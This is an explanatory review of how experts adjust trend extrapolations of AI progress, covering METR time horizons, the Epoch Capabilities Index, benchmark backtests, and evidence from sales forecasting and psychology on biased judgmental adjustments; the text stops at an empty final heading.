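# How experts adjust trend extrapolations of AI progress, and where they err

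## Extrapolations, adjustments and how to measure their error

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often start from a quantity that researchers have measured for several years, such as the computation that goes into a model, the scores that models reach on standard tests, or the price of a given result. An extrapolation continues such a trend at its past rate. Experts usually move the extrapolated figure up or down, because they expect a chip shortage, for example, or gains from a new training method. The adjustment is the difference between their forecast and the extrapolation of the same quantity.

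Companies have treated sales forecasts this way for decades, and much of the method for judging adjustments comes from that work. Software produces a baseline, the unadjusted forecast used for comparison, and managers then change it. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes this as a quick way for practitioners to add what they know to the statistics. *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter in an OTexts textbook, is more cautious and recommends adjusting only with important information that the statistical model lacks. For AI, it is still an open question whether experts' adjustments err in a consistent direction, or even by a consistent amount. If they do, anyone who reads a forecast could correct for the error.

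### Trends in compute, scores and cost

Training compute, the total computation used to build a model, has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year for leading models since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Growth by a constant factor is exponential, and it appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same number. The slope is easiest to read as a doubling time, which is six months for fourfold annual growth and 4.6 months for sixfold. Some forecasters instead use effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the gain from more efficient algorithms. If training compute grows fourfold and algorithms come to need a third as much compute for the same result, effective compute grows twelvefold.

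Time horizons also go on a log scale. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation organisation METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. Both describe how hard a task the AI can manage rather than how long the AI spends on it.

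Scores on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, cannot keep rising in a straight line because they cannot exceed 100%. A score of 85% that rose ten points a year would reach 105% in two years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that scores generally follow an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as the test approaches saturation, the point at which scores are near the maximum and no longer measure progress. They model a score as an S-shaped function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. If capability rises steadily, a suitable change of scale will turn the S into a straight line.

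That scale is the logit, which equals ln(s/(100 − s)) for a score of s percent. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) includes it among the ways to prepare scores before predicting missing ones. The fraction s/(100 − s) is the odds of a right answer. Going from 2% to 4% raises the odds from 2/98 (0.0204) to 4/96 (0.0417), a factor of 2.04, so the logit rises by ln 2.04, or about 0.71. The same logit step from 10% raises the odds from 0.111 to 0.227, which gives a score of about 18.5%. Adding two percentage points instead would give a forecast of 12%. Near 100%, a logit step again covers fewer percentage points, and going from 96% to 98% is as large a step as going from 2% to 4%.

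Equal logit steps are not necessarily equal gains in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that the choice of curve fixes the size of the steps by assumption, and that other curves can fit the same scores about as well. The logit is adequate for extrapolation because it keeps forecasts inside the possible range and tends to straighten the trend line, but it doesn't justify claiming that one model is twice as capable as another.

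Forecasters extrapolate falling costs in two ways. They can plot cost against time and assume that it halves at a fixed interval. Or they can use an experience curve, also called Wright's law, in which unit cost drops by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. At 20% per doubling, a unit that cost $100 costs $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. An experience curve also requires a forecast of production, which adds another source of error. As long as cumulative production grows exponentially, both methods give the same exponential fall in cost over time.

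### What experts change

Few experts report both their trend extrapolation and how they adjusted it. Ajeya Cotra did so for her January 2026 forecast of the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, which she raised to 24 because recent doublings might have been faster than older ones. A month later, she thought even 24 hours was far too low.

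Downward adjustments are more varied. The simplest is damping, which means forecasting slower growth than the trend implies. For example, a forecaster might predict that a quantity that has tripled every year will grow by a factor of only 2.5 a year. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) notes in its review of experiments that people who forecast by judgment tend to flatten straight trends. Damping can therefore be a habit as well as a reasoned correction.

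A forecaster may instead expect a return to an older, slower trend, for a stated reason. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) put the current doubling time at about 3.5 months and guessed that it would return to the earlier seven months during 2026 or 2027, once developers could no longer scale up reinforcement learning (training by reward) so quickly. Over one year, time horizons would grow nearly elevenfold at the faster rate and 3.3-fold at the slower one.

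Others assume a ceiling. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. They offered this as a competing hypothesis, not as a rigorous forecast. Their curve fits the past hours much more closely than METR's exponential, but they concede that the comparison is unfair because they fitted theirs to hours and METR fitted its own to the logarithm of hours. METR's reply to such fits is that the left side of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. A ceiling can also come from the test itself. In her original forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra used a broader trend to estimate that models would score about 85% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems,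 then lowered this to 80% because progress would probably slow near saturation.

Extrapolation assumes continuity, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a sudden stall. An expert can allow for a break in the trend by putting some probability on one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports an example. On three of the four measures of progress it compares, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, brought a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast.

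Many experts also discount benchmark gains when they forecast real use. METR gives grounds for this, since its tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, the people whose times set the baseline had no prior context, and AI agents did worse on messier tasks. The discount may be sensible, but it changes the quantity being forecast. A forecaster who starts from a time horizon and ends with a number of automated jobs is no longer extrapolating the original trend, so the difference between the two figures is not an adjustment in the sense above.

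Lastly, an expert can keep the central forecast and widen the interval around it. Cotra expected a poll of Americans' net optimism about AI to stay near its latest value, at +4 points, but gave a 20th percentile of −10 and an 80th percentile of +8. Comparing only central forecasts will not detect this kind of adjustment.

### Separating the expert's error from the trend's

Call the expert's forecast F, the baseline B and the outcome O. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, write the final forecast as the baseline plus an adjustment. For quantities that grow by multiplication, ratios work better than differences, and percentages have a flaw that Davydenko and Fildes (2013) describe in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*: a manager who doubles a forecast raises it by 100%, while one who halves it lowers it by only 50%. Logarithms remove the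 imbalance, since doubling adds 0.69 and halving subtracts 0.69. The total error then splits into two parts:

ln F − ln O = (ln F − ln B) + (ln B − ln O)

The first bracket is the expert's adjustment, and the second is the baseline's error. For benchmark scores, we use logits instead of logarithms. If the outcome is twice the baseline, an expert who left the baseline unchanged is too low by 0.69 on the log scale, and all of that error comes from the trend.

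A ratio then compares the adjustment that the expert made with the one that would have been right:

a = (ln F − ln B) / (ln O − ln B)

If a is above 0, the expert adjusted in the right direction, and if a = 1, the adjustment was also the ideal size. The total error is (a − 1)(ln O − ln B). This is smaller in magnitude than the baseline's error only if a − 1 lies between −1 and 1, which means that a lies between 0 and 2. An expert can therefore overshoot and still improve accuracy if the adjustment is less than twice the ideal size, but a larger one is worse than no adjustment.

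*JudgeCast* (2026) lists failures of an automated system that adjusts forecasts, and they fit this scheme. In some cases the system moved the forecast the wrong way, so *a* is negative. In others the baseline was already close and the adjustment was unnecessary, so *a* is very large, with either sign, or undefined if the baseline equals the outcome. These cases can make the average of *a* over many forecasts misleading, so the median is safer. The paper also describes forecasts in which the needed correction changed sign partway through the period while the adjustment stayed on one side, which a value of *a* for a single date would miss.

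An invented example shows how much depends on the baseline. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 2 hours, and the task is to forecast the figure one year on. With a doubling time of 7 months the extrapolation is 2 × 2^(12/7), or 6.6 hours. With a doubling time of 4 months there are three doublings, and it is 16 hours. A forecaster who cannot decide between the slopes splits the difference on the log scale and says 10.2 hours. (The ordinary average would be 11.3.)

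| Outcome | Total error, ln F − ln O | a, from the 6.6-hour baseline | a, from the 16-hour baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | +0.72 | −1.64 | 0.38 |
| 8 hours | +0.25 | 2.25 | 0.64 |
| 12 hours | −0.16 | 0.74 | 1.55 |
| 20 hours | −0.67 | 0.40 | −2.00 |

In the last row, the forecast was about half the outcome, whichever baseline is used. Relative to the slow trend, the forecaster was right to adjust upward but should have gone further, whereas relative to the fast trend, the forecaster adjusted downward unnecessarily and made the forecast worse.

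### Choosing a baseline for experts who state none

Since most experts publish only F, someone else has to supply B and infer the adjustment afterwards. Historical data are seldom enough to determine which slope to use. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of its measures. On the three measures that showed acceleration, several of the faster-than-linear curves predicted about equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

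Revising the measurements also changes the extrapolation. According to the post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* (2026), a revised set of tasks and testing software cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. That raises a one-year extrapolation by almost half, with no change in the models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared six systems' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with their scores on its harder successor. A given difference between systems was about the same size on both tests when measured on the logit scale (a slope of 0.98), but nearly twice as large on the harder test when measured on a logarithmic scale. An analyst who joins the two tests into one trend will therefore get a different baseline from each scale. With only six systems, the comparison could not reliably detect a departure from equal differences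 much smaller than 25%, so even the agreement on the logit scale is uncertain.

An analyst who knows the outcome can usually make the same expert look too cautious or too bold by choosing a different slope for the baseline. Setting the rule for the baseline in advance helps, as does reporting more than one baseline.

The no-change forecast assumes that the quantity stays at its latest value, so it requires no choice of slope. Davydenko and Fildes discuss an error measure that uses this forecast as its benchmark, under the statistical name "random walk". The benchmark is hard to beat for an opinion poll but easy to beat for a quantity that doubles several times a year. In the example above, the no-change forecast is 2 hours. If the outcome is 12 hours, the forecaster's a against this benchmark is 0.91, which looks like near-perfect judgment.

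### Looking for a consistent lean

A single forecast is weak evidence of bias, so researchers usually average the signed error, the forecast minus the outcome, over many forecasts. Random errors tend to cancel in the average, while a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low remains. Davydenko and Fildes subtract the forecast from the outcome instead, so a positive error in their work means that the forecast was too low. With the usual convention, a positive error in a forecast of a date means that the experts expected the event too late, and so underestimated progress.

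A forecast's signed error can be measured only after the question resolves, when the outcome is known and the forecast can be scored. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had within three months moved his median date for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028. He had come to think his previous date was too late, but this revision doesn't establish how large his error was.

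Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Cotra listed five tasks that she thought AI would probably manage by the end of 2026 and gave each about 80%, so she expected to be right on four. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would still get all five about a third of the time if the questions were independent, so a short list is weak evidence of calibration. For a calibrated forecaster, 60% of outcomes should also fall between the 20th and 80th percentiles of their forecasts. Superforecasters are people whom researchers select for unusually accurate records on large numbers of resolved questions in earlier forecasting tournaments.

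Another difficulty is that errors in AI forecasts tend to be correlated. One unexpectedly strong model can beat the forecasts on ten benchmarks in the same week, and those ten errors, all with the same sign, are closer to one observation than to ten. The outcomes also share sources. In Costa's audit of public measurements, 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results came from a single METR programme, so a flaw in its tasks would push many signed errors in the same direction.

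## How well unadjusted trends have predicted AI progress

To judge an adjustment, we need to know how accurate the unadjusted extrapolation was. Researchers usually check this with a backtest, in which they fit a curve to only the early data, extend it, and compare the result with later data. The main backtests of AI benchmark scores date from 2024 and early 2025 and cover short periods.

### Backtests on benchmark scores

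In 2024 David Owen related scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, to the compute used to train each model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) reports that he could predict the aggregate score but not performance on individual tasks. The aggregate is easier to predict because a model that does unexpectedly well on one task may do unexpectedly badly on another, so the errors partly cancel. Compute is also an imperfect guide because some developers train much better models than others with the same amount.

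*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoided this problem by predicting from other test scores instead. The researchers collected standard benchmark scores for 77 open models and found that three underlying dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, which they interpreted as general capability, accounted for nearly 80%. They then fitted an S-curve from these dimensions to the score on a harder task. In their standard test, they fitted the curve on 47 weaker models, none with more training compute than the small open model Llama-2-7B, and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The squared errors were much smaller than when predicting from compute. In May 2024 they also published curves for predicting the scores of future models. By September they could check these on 20 new models, and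 the predictions were again accurate.

However, this method predicts a new model's score on one test from its scores on others, so it requires a model that already exists and doesn't predict when a score will be reached. Ruan and colleagues also tested only simple prompting and left the use of heavy computation while answering to later work. Reasoning models, which depend on that computation, arrived within months, so both 2024 papers describe an earlier period when progress came mostly from larger training runs.

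Pimpale and colleagues did forecast by date, comparing six methods on 38 models. Each time, they fitted the method to older models and predicted the scores of the best newer ones. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, either the first of Ruan's dimensions or an Elo rating, which is based on users' votes between pairs of answers. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a typical error size that gives large errors more weight. An error of 0.08 is about 8 percentage points.

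| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the general-capability dimension | 0.105 | 0.082 |

An error of 8 to 10 points is fairly small, but some of the test periods lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer ones. Because the errors were squared, the table can't be used to tell whether the forecasts were consistently too high or too low. The compute-based methods have since become hard to use because developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models.

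They forecast that in January 2026 agents would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, with a simple set-up and 87% with the best set-up available. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the corresponding figures were 55% and 66%. On RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research, they expected a score of 0.73, where 1 is the expert baseline. They warned that these forecasts might all be too low because nearly all their data came from models without extended reasoning. The SWE-bench forecast is also hard to grade, because a result of 70%, for example, would be well above one figure and well below the other, so an analyst could use it to argue that the forecast was too low or too high.

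### How METR turns task lengths into a trend

A time horizon takes more steps to measure than a benchmark score. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, from single steps of a second or so to software projects of up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of the task. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the length themselves. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the team fitted a curve for each agent:

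p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. A ratio of five implies a β of 0.86, and an agent with that β would succeed on about 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon.

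The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date. The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The fitted line has it doubling every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The doubling time for the 80% horizon was almost the same, at 204 days.

Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's measured horizon. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so an unusually easy selection would raise every model's horizon. If it raised them all by the same factor, the trend line would move up but keep the same slope.

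The paper already contained signs of a faster trend. The o3 result was further above the long-run trend than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006), and a trend fitted to models from 2024 onwards doubled every 143 days. The team had low confidence in this faster trend because it was based on only seven leading models. A forecaster in the spring of 2025 could therefore defend extrapolating either trend, and the two soon gave very different predictions.

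### Later readings against the original trend

METR's later readings allow a rough test of both. The table below starts from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 and extrapolates to the day METR posted each later reading. The readings come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last column uses the doubling time of about 70 days that Kwa and colleagues found when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified.

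| Model, and date of METR's posting | Reading | 207-day doubling | 143-day doubling | 70-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 4.9 hours | 4.2 | 6.1 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2, early February 2026 | 5.9 hours | 4.9 | 7.6 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, late February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.2 | 8.2 | 40 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 6.7 | 12 | 85 |

The seven-month trend was too low every time. Its signed error on the log scale went from −0.15 in December to −0.87 or worse in May, when the forecast was less than half the outcome. The 143-day trend was more accurate, though it was too high for the first two models and too low for the last two. The 70-day trend was far too high for the first three readings.

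This is a rough test. Some of the gap may come from the new task set that METR introduced in January 2026, after it had measured o3 on the old one. Individual measurements also have wide error bars, and METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in March. But two features of the comparison make the seven-month trend look better. The comparison starts from o3, which was already above the trend line, and it ends at the posting dates, which are later than the models' release dates and so give the extrapolation more time to grow.

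The series is also close to the limit of what its tasks can measure. METR warns that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Its list of updates stops in May 2026 and names three newer models that have no reading: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, treat the Mythos reading as the end of the plot and think it would be difficult to extend the method beyond its longest tasks, which take a person about 30 hours.

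A ceiling like this biases the grading of forecasts. A measurement of "at least 16 hours" shows that a forecast of 8 hours was too low, but not whether a forecast of 60 hours was too high. Unless METR or someone else builds longer tasks, people grading forecasts for 2026 will catch underestimates of the time horizon but miss many overestimates.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids the ceiling of any single test by putting many tests on one scale. The version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the same models take several tests, the fit can estimate each test's difficulty and each model's capability, and so compare models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the published index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model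 relative to them.

When Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted a line with a single bend to the leading models, the bend fell in April 2024. Capability on their index rose by 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95. METR's change from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time is a speed-up by a factor of 1.75, so the two series agree fairly well, although they are not independent because they include many of the same models. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting the index to time horizons gives a doubling time of about 6.4 months for the slower slope and 3.3 months for the faster one.

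The statistical evidence for this acceleration is weaker than those figures suggest. The team had set a ratio of 2 as the threshold for reporting an acceleration, and 1.95 falls just short. They also ran the procedure on simulated data in which progress was steady, and on average it still found an acceleration in 38% of cases. They recommend using it to flag a possible change and then looking for other evidence. In this case, METR's time horizons and the shift to reasoning models at about the same time are some evidence of an acceleration.

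They also extrapolated the index from September 2024, using only data up to then, and slightly underpredicted the following year's models. They had deliberately chosen the worst starting date, just as reasoning models appeared, so the size of the miss is not typical, but it was in the same direction as in METR's series.

Forecasters can see that a trend has changed without knowing whether the new slope will last. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would continue at the faster pace or return to the old one. He often set his forecasts halfway between the two, and progress then stayed on the faster trend. Using the slower slope was reasonable at the time, and much of the resulting error came from that choice of baseline rather than from experts' later adjustments.

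### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Even the faster slope may now underestimate progress. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff had access to internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main finding that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

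Anthropic's own version of the Epoch AI index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period used for comparison began roughly when growth in Epoch AI's index sped up, so this would be a second acceleration. If 1.9 is right, a forecaster who extended the earlier trend for a year from October 2025 would have predicted only about half of that year's rise.

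Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the estimate is 1.4, extrapolating the old slope would have predicted about 70% of the rise, a much smaller error.

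Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors were more important in late 2025.

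That attribution matters because extrapolating a capability trend doesn't account for what causes it. If AI assistance is now a main driver of progress, the slope should keep rising as the assistants improve, unless something else becomes scarce. A straight-line extrapolation of the index would then be too low again, for a reason forecasters could have identified in advance.

### How the fitting choices move the forecast

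Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a 50% horizon of one month of human work, counted as 167 hours. Reaching that from o3's 110 minutes takes about six and a half doublings, which would end in late 2028 with a 207-day doubling time, in November 2027 with 143 days, and in July 2026 with 70 days. Their central estimate from the long-run fit was somewhat later, in mid-2029, because o3 lay above the fitted line. When they varied the tasks, runs, models and noise in human times, the 80% interval was still only about two years wide. Switching to the 2024–2025 window moved half of the probability into late 2026 and 2027, so the choice of fitting window mattered about as much as all the measured sources of noise together.

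The Epoch index shows a similar pattern over a longer period. Projecting its slopes from before and after April 2024 forward three years gives results that differ by about one unit of capability. Under the conversion formula, that modest difference on the index corresponds to about a 40-fold difference in time horizon.

Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the curve. For models released up to March 2025, METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic fits (a hyperbolic curve speeds up until it reaches infinity at a definite date), and the exponential fitted best by a wide margin. But a good fit to past data doesn't establish which curve future progress will follow, as the dispute over Ge and colleagues' S-curve showed.

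Nguyen and Fithian question a different assumption that METR uses to calculate horizons, that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they fitted a curve that could bend to match the results. It was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks within that range were about equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's on all twelve scores they used, and much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

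Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that the faster trend after 2024 is not just an effect of models crossing this easy stretch. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time, the abilities followed METR's published horizons almost exactly after rescaling. Forecasts that extend to longer tasks still call for caution, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the relationship should stay straight beyond 30 hours. Another flat or steep stretch would change the horizon's growth rate even if models kept improving at the same rate.

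Changing the benchmark can also change the slope. The 70-day doubling time on SWE-bench Verified is probably due in part to how that benchmark measures task length. Its annotators estimated how long an engineer already familiar with the code would need, and compared with the times of METR's contractors, they underestimated the easiest tasks most. This lowers the time horizons of weaker models and steepens the trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, where much of the data was less robust. It found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. A forecaster can therefore expect an exponential trend in another domain with some confidence, but not a particular time horizon.

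### Choosing tests that models are about to pass

People who build benchmarks want tasks that current models fail. Kwa and colleagues cite HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers filtered the questions against the best language models of the time. Those models missed some of the remaining questions through bad luck or a quirk. The next model will get many of these right without being much more capable, so the first part of the curve will exaggerate progress.

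Popularity also creates a selection effect, because tests attract forecasting questions when their scores have just started to rise. When every model scores zero, forecasters have no trend to fit. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. On FrontierMath, Todd's figures rise from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by more than 23. If most questions concern tests that are about to rise like this, forecasters who expect moderate gains will look too cautious overall, even when the general rate of progress has not changed.

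The two main series are also vulnerable to this problem, but less so. METR tests models of very different ability on the same tasks, which range in length from seconds to many hours, so its trend does not depend on one test's steep phase. The Epoch index estimates each benchmark's difficulty, so it can account for a new test being hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet scored well, and that its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

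Neither series can correct for training that favours the kinds of tasks benchmarks can include. As *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out, reinforcement learning works best on automatically scored tasks such as METR's. AI could therefore improve faster on those tasks than on ordinary work. To check for this, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or an environment that changes during the task. Scores improved about as fast on the messier half as on the rest. That comparison covers models only up to early 2025, and even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

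## Human adjustments in laboratory and company data

Few AI forecasters record their baseline, so the best evidence on adjustments comes from other fields. Companies that forecast sales have records of the baseline, the final forecast and the outcome for thousands of products. Psychologists can create similar records by generating a series from a known formula and asking people to continue it.

### Sales forecasts at four companies

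Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies: three manufacturers (of drugs, food and household products) and a retailer. At each company, forecasting, marketing, production and sales staff met and adjusted some of the software's forecasts for the next period. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction.

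An earlier working paper from the same project, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), reports the results separately for upward and downward adjustments. In the table below, errors are percentages of actual sales, and the means exclude the most extreme 2%. The last column gives the share of each adjustment that, according to a fitted model, would have produced the best forecasts.

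| Adjustments | Wrong direction | Median error, baseline → adjusted | Mean error, baseline → adjusted | Best share to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 34.4% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 29.1% → 39.6% | 0.45 |
| Manufacturers, downward | 28.3% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 46.9% → 26.6% | 0.99 |
| Retailer, upward | 50.6% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 32.1% → 64.9% | 0.27 |
| Retailer, downward | 20.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 40.9% → 28.5% | 0.62 |

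The manufacturers' planners made downward adjustments that were about the right size on average, but their upward adjustments should have been less than half as large. They picked the right products for upward adjustment, since the median baseline forecast for those products was 9.8% too low, but their changes left the median forecast 9.4% too high. The median size of the error fell slightly while the mean rose by a third, because a few very bad adjustments outweighed many slightly helpful ones.

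The retailer's figures are harder to interpret. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) found in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that its planners often estimated how much stock to hold so that the shop would rarely run out, and called that number a forecast. Much of the apparent optimism was therefore a safety margin. Similarly, a person can give an early date for a dangerous AI capability because they want others to be ready by then.

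Larger adjustments were more likely to go in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 74% of the larger half did, against 55% of the smaller half. Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that planners need some courage to make a large change, so they make one only on good evidence, whereas small changes are often tinkering or hedging. But the working paper also found that the upward bias tended to grow with the size of the adjustment, so planners gave too much weight to the information they thought most important.

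Late sales do not seem to explain why planners' adjustments went the wrong way. Fildes and colleagues looked at the period after each wrong-way adjustment. If the extra sales had only been late, few of the next adjustments should have been wrong, but 33% were, about the same as the overall rate.

### Later evidence on planners' biases

The average benefit looks smaller in a larger sample. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically reduced bias and improved accuracy for just over half of the products, though this varied somewhat between datasets. Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, report that downward adjustments again did better than upward ones, and that planners made poor use of relevant information and seemed to respond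 to irrelevant factors.

Upward bias can also persist for years. OTexts describes an Australian committee of government and industry experts who adjusted statistical forecasts of domestic tourism. A 2008 analysis found the published forecasts too optimistic, especially for the long run, and data up to 2011 showed that they were still too optimistic. OTexts raises the possibility that the committee confused forecasts with targets.

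Planners differ in their biases. *Biases in judgmental adjustments of statistical forecasts* (Eroglu and Croxton, 2010) examined optimism, anchoring (staying too close to a starting figure) and overreaction. Personality and motivation had significant effects on these biases. Planners' beliefs about how much they controlled events at work did not affect the biases, but did influence how willing they were to adjust forecasts at all. A group's average bias therefore depends partly on who is in it, and a correction estimated from one group may not suit another.

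Overreaction can make forecasts too high or too low. In *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin describe how a planner who sees sales come in well above the forecast, largely by chance, can take this as a lasting rise and make the next forecast too high. An AI forecaster could make the same mistake after a surprisingly strong model, and the opposite mistake after a disappointing one.

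### Underestimating exponential growth

In experiments on growing series, people have usually leaned the other way. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked participants to continue exponential series by intuition, and the participants grossly underestimated the growth. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) summarise the result as a formula in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. If the series is y = e^(bx), it grows by a factor of e^b at each step, but people continued it as though the factor were

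αe^(βb)

where α was 1 or a little above and β was typically below 0.2. Suppose that a quantity doubles at every step, so that b is 0.69. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person would expect growth of only 15% a step. After five steps the quantity would have grown 32-fold, and the person would have expected it to double.

Giving people more data points did not help, as the title of the 1978 paper states. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found that people made considerably smaller errors when shown the same kind of process as a decrease. People may therefore extrapolate the falling cost of an AI result better than the rising capability that the same money buys.

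People also underestimate exponential growth less when they are given a doubling time instead of a percentage growth rate. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked two groups about the spread of a disease, giving one a daily growth rate and the other the equivalent doubling time. When cases grew by 26% a day and the correct answer was about a million, the median guess was 15,000. When the question said that cases doubled every three days, the median was 256,000, about a quarter of the correct answer. The share who underestimated fell from 90% to 67%. For slower growth of 9% a day, it fell from 65% to 41%. METR publishes its trend as a doubling time, which is the more helpful form.

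Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extrapolate scatterplots. The participants extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias, but they consistently underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy, whether they answered by pointing or by giving a number. A logarithmic axis should therefore help, because it shows exponential growth as a straight line.

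*Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of this research, notes that the bias occurs even among people with advanced education in mathematics. But these experiments mostly tested intuition, and an AI expert who extends a trend with a calculator or fitting software does not have to guess how it compounds.

### Flattening trends on a graph

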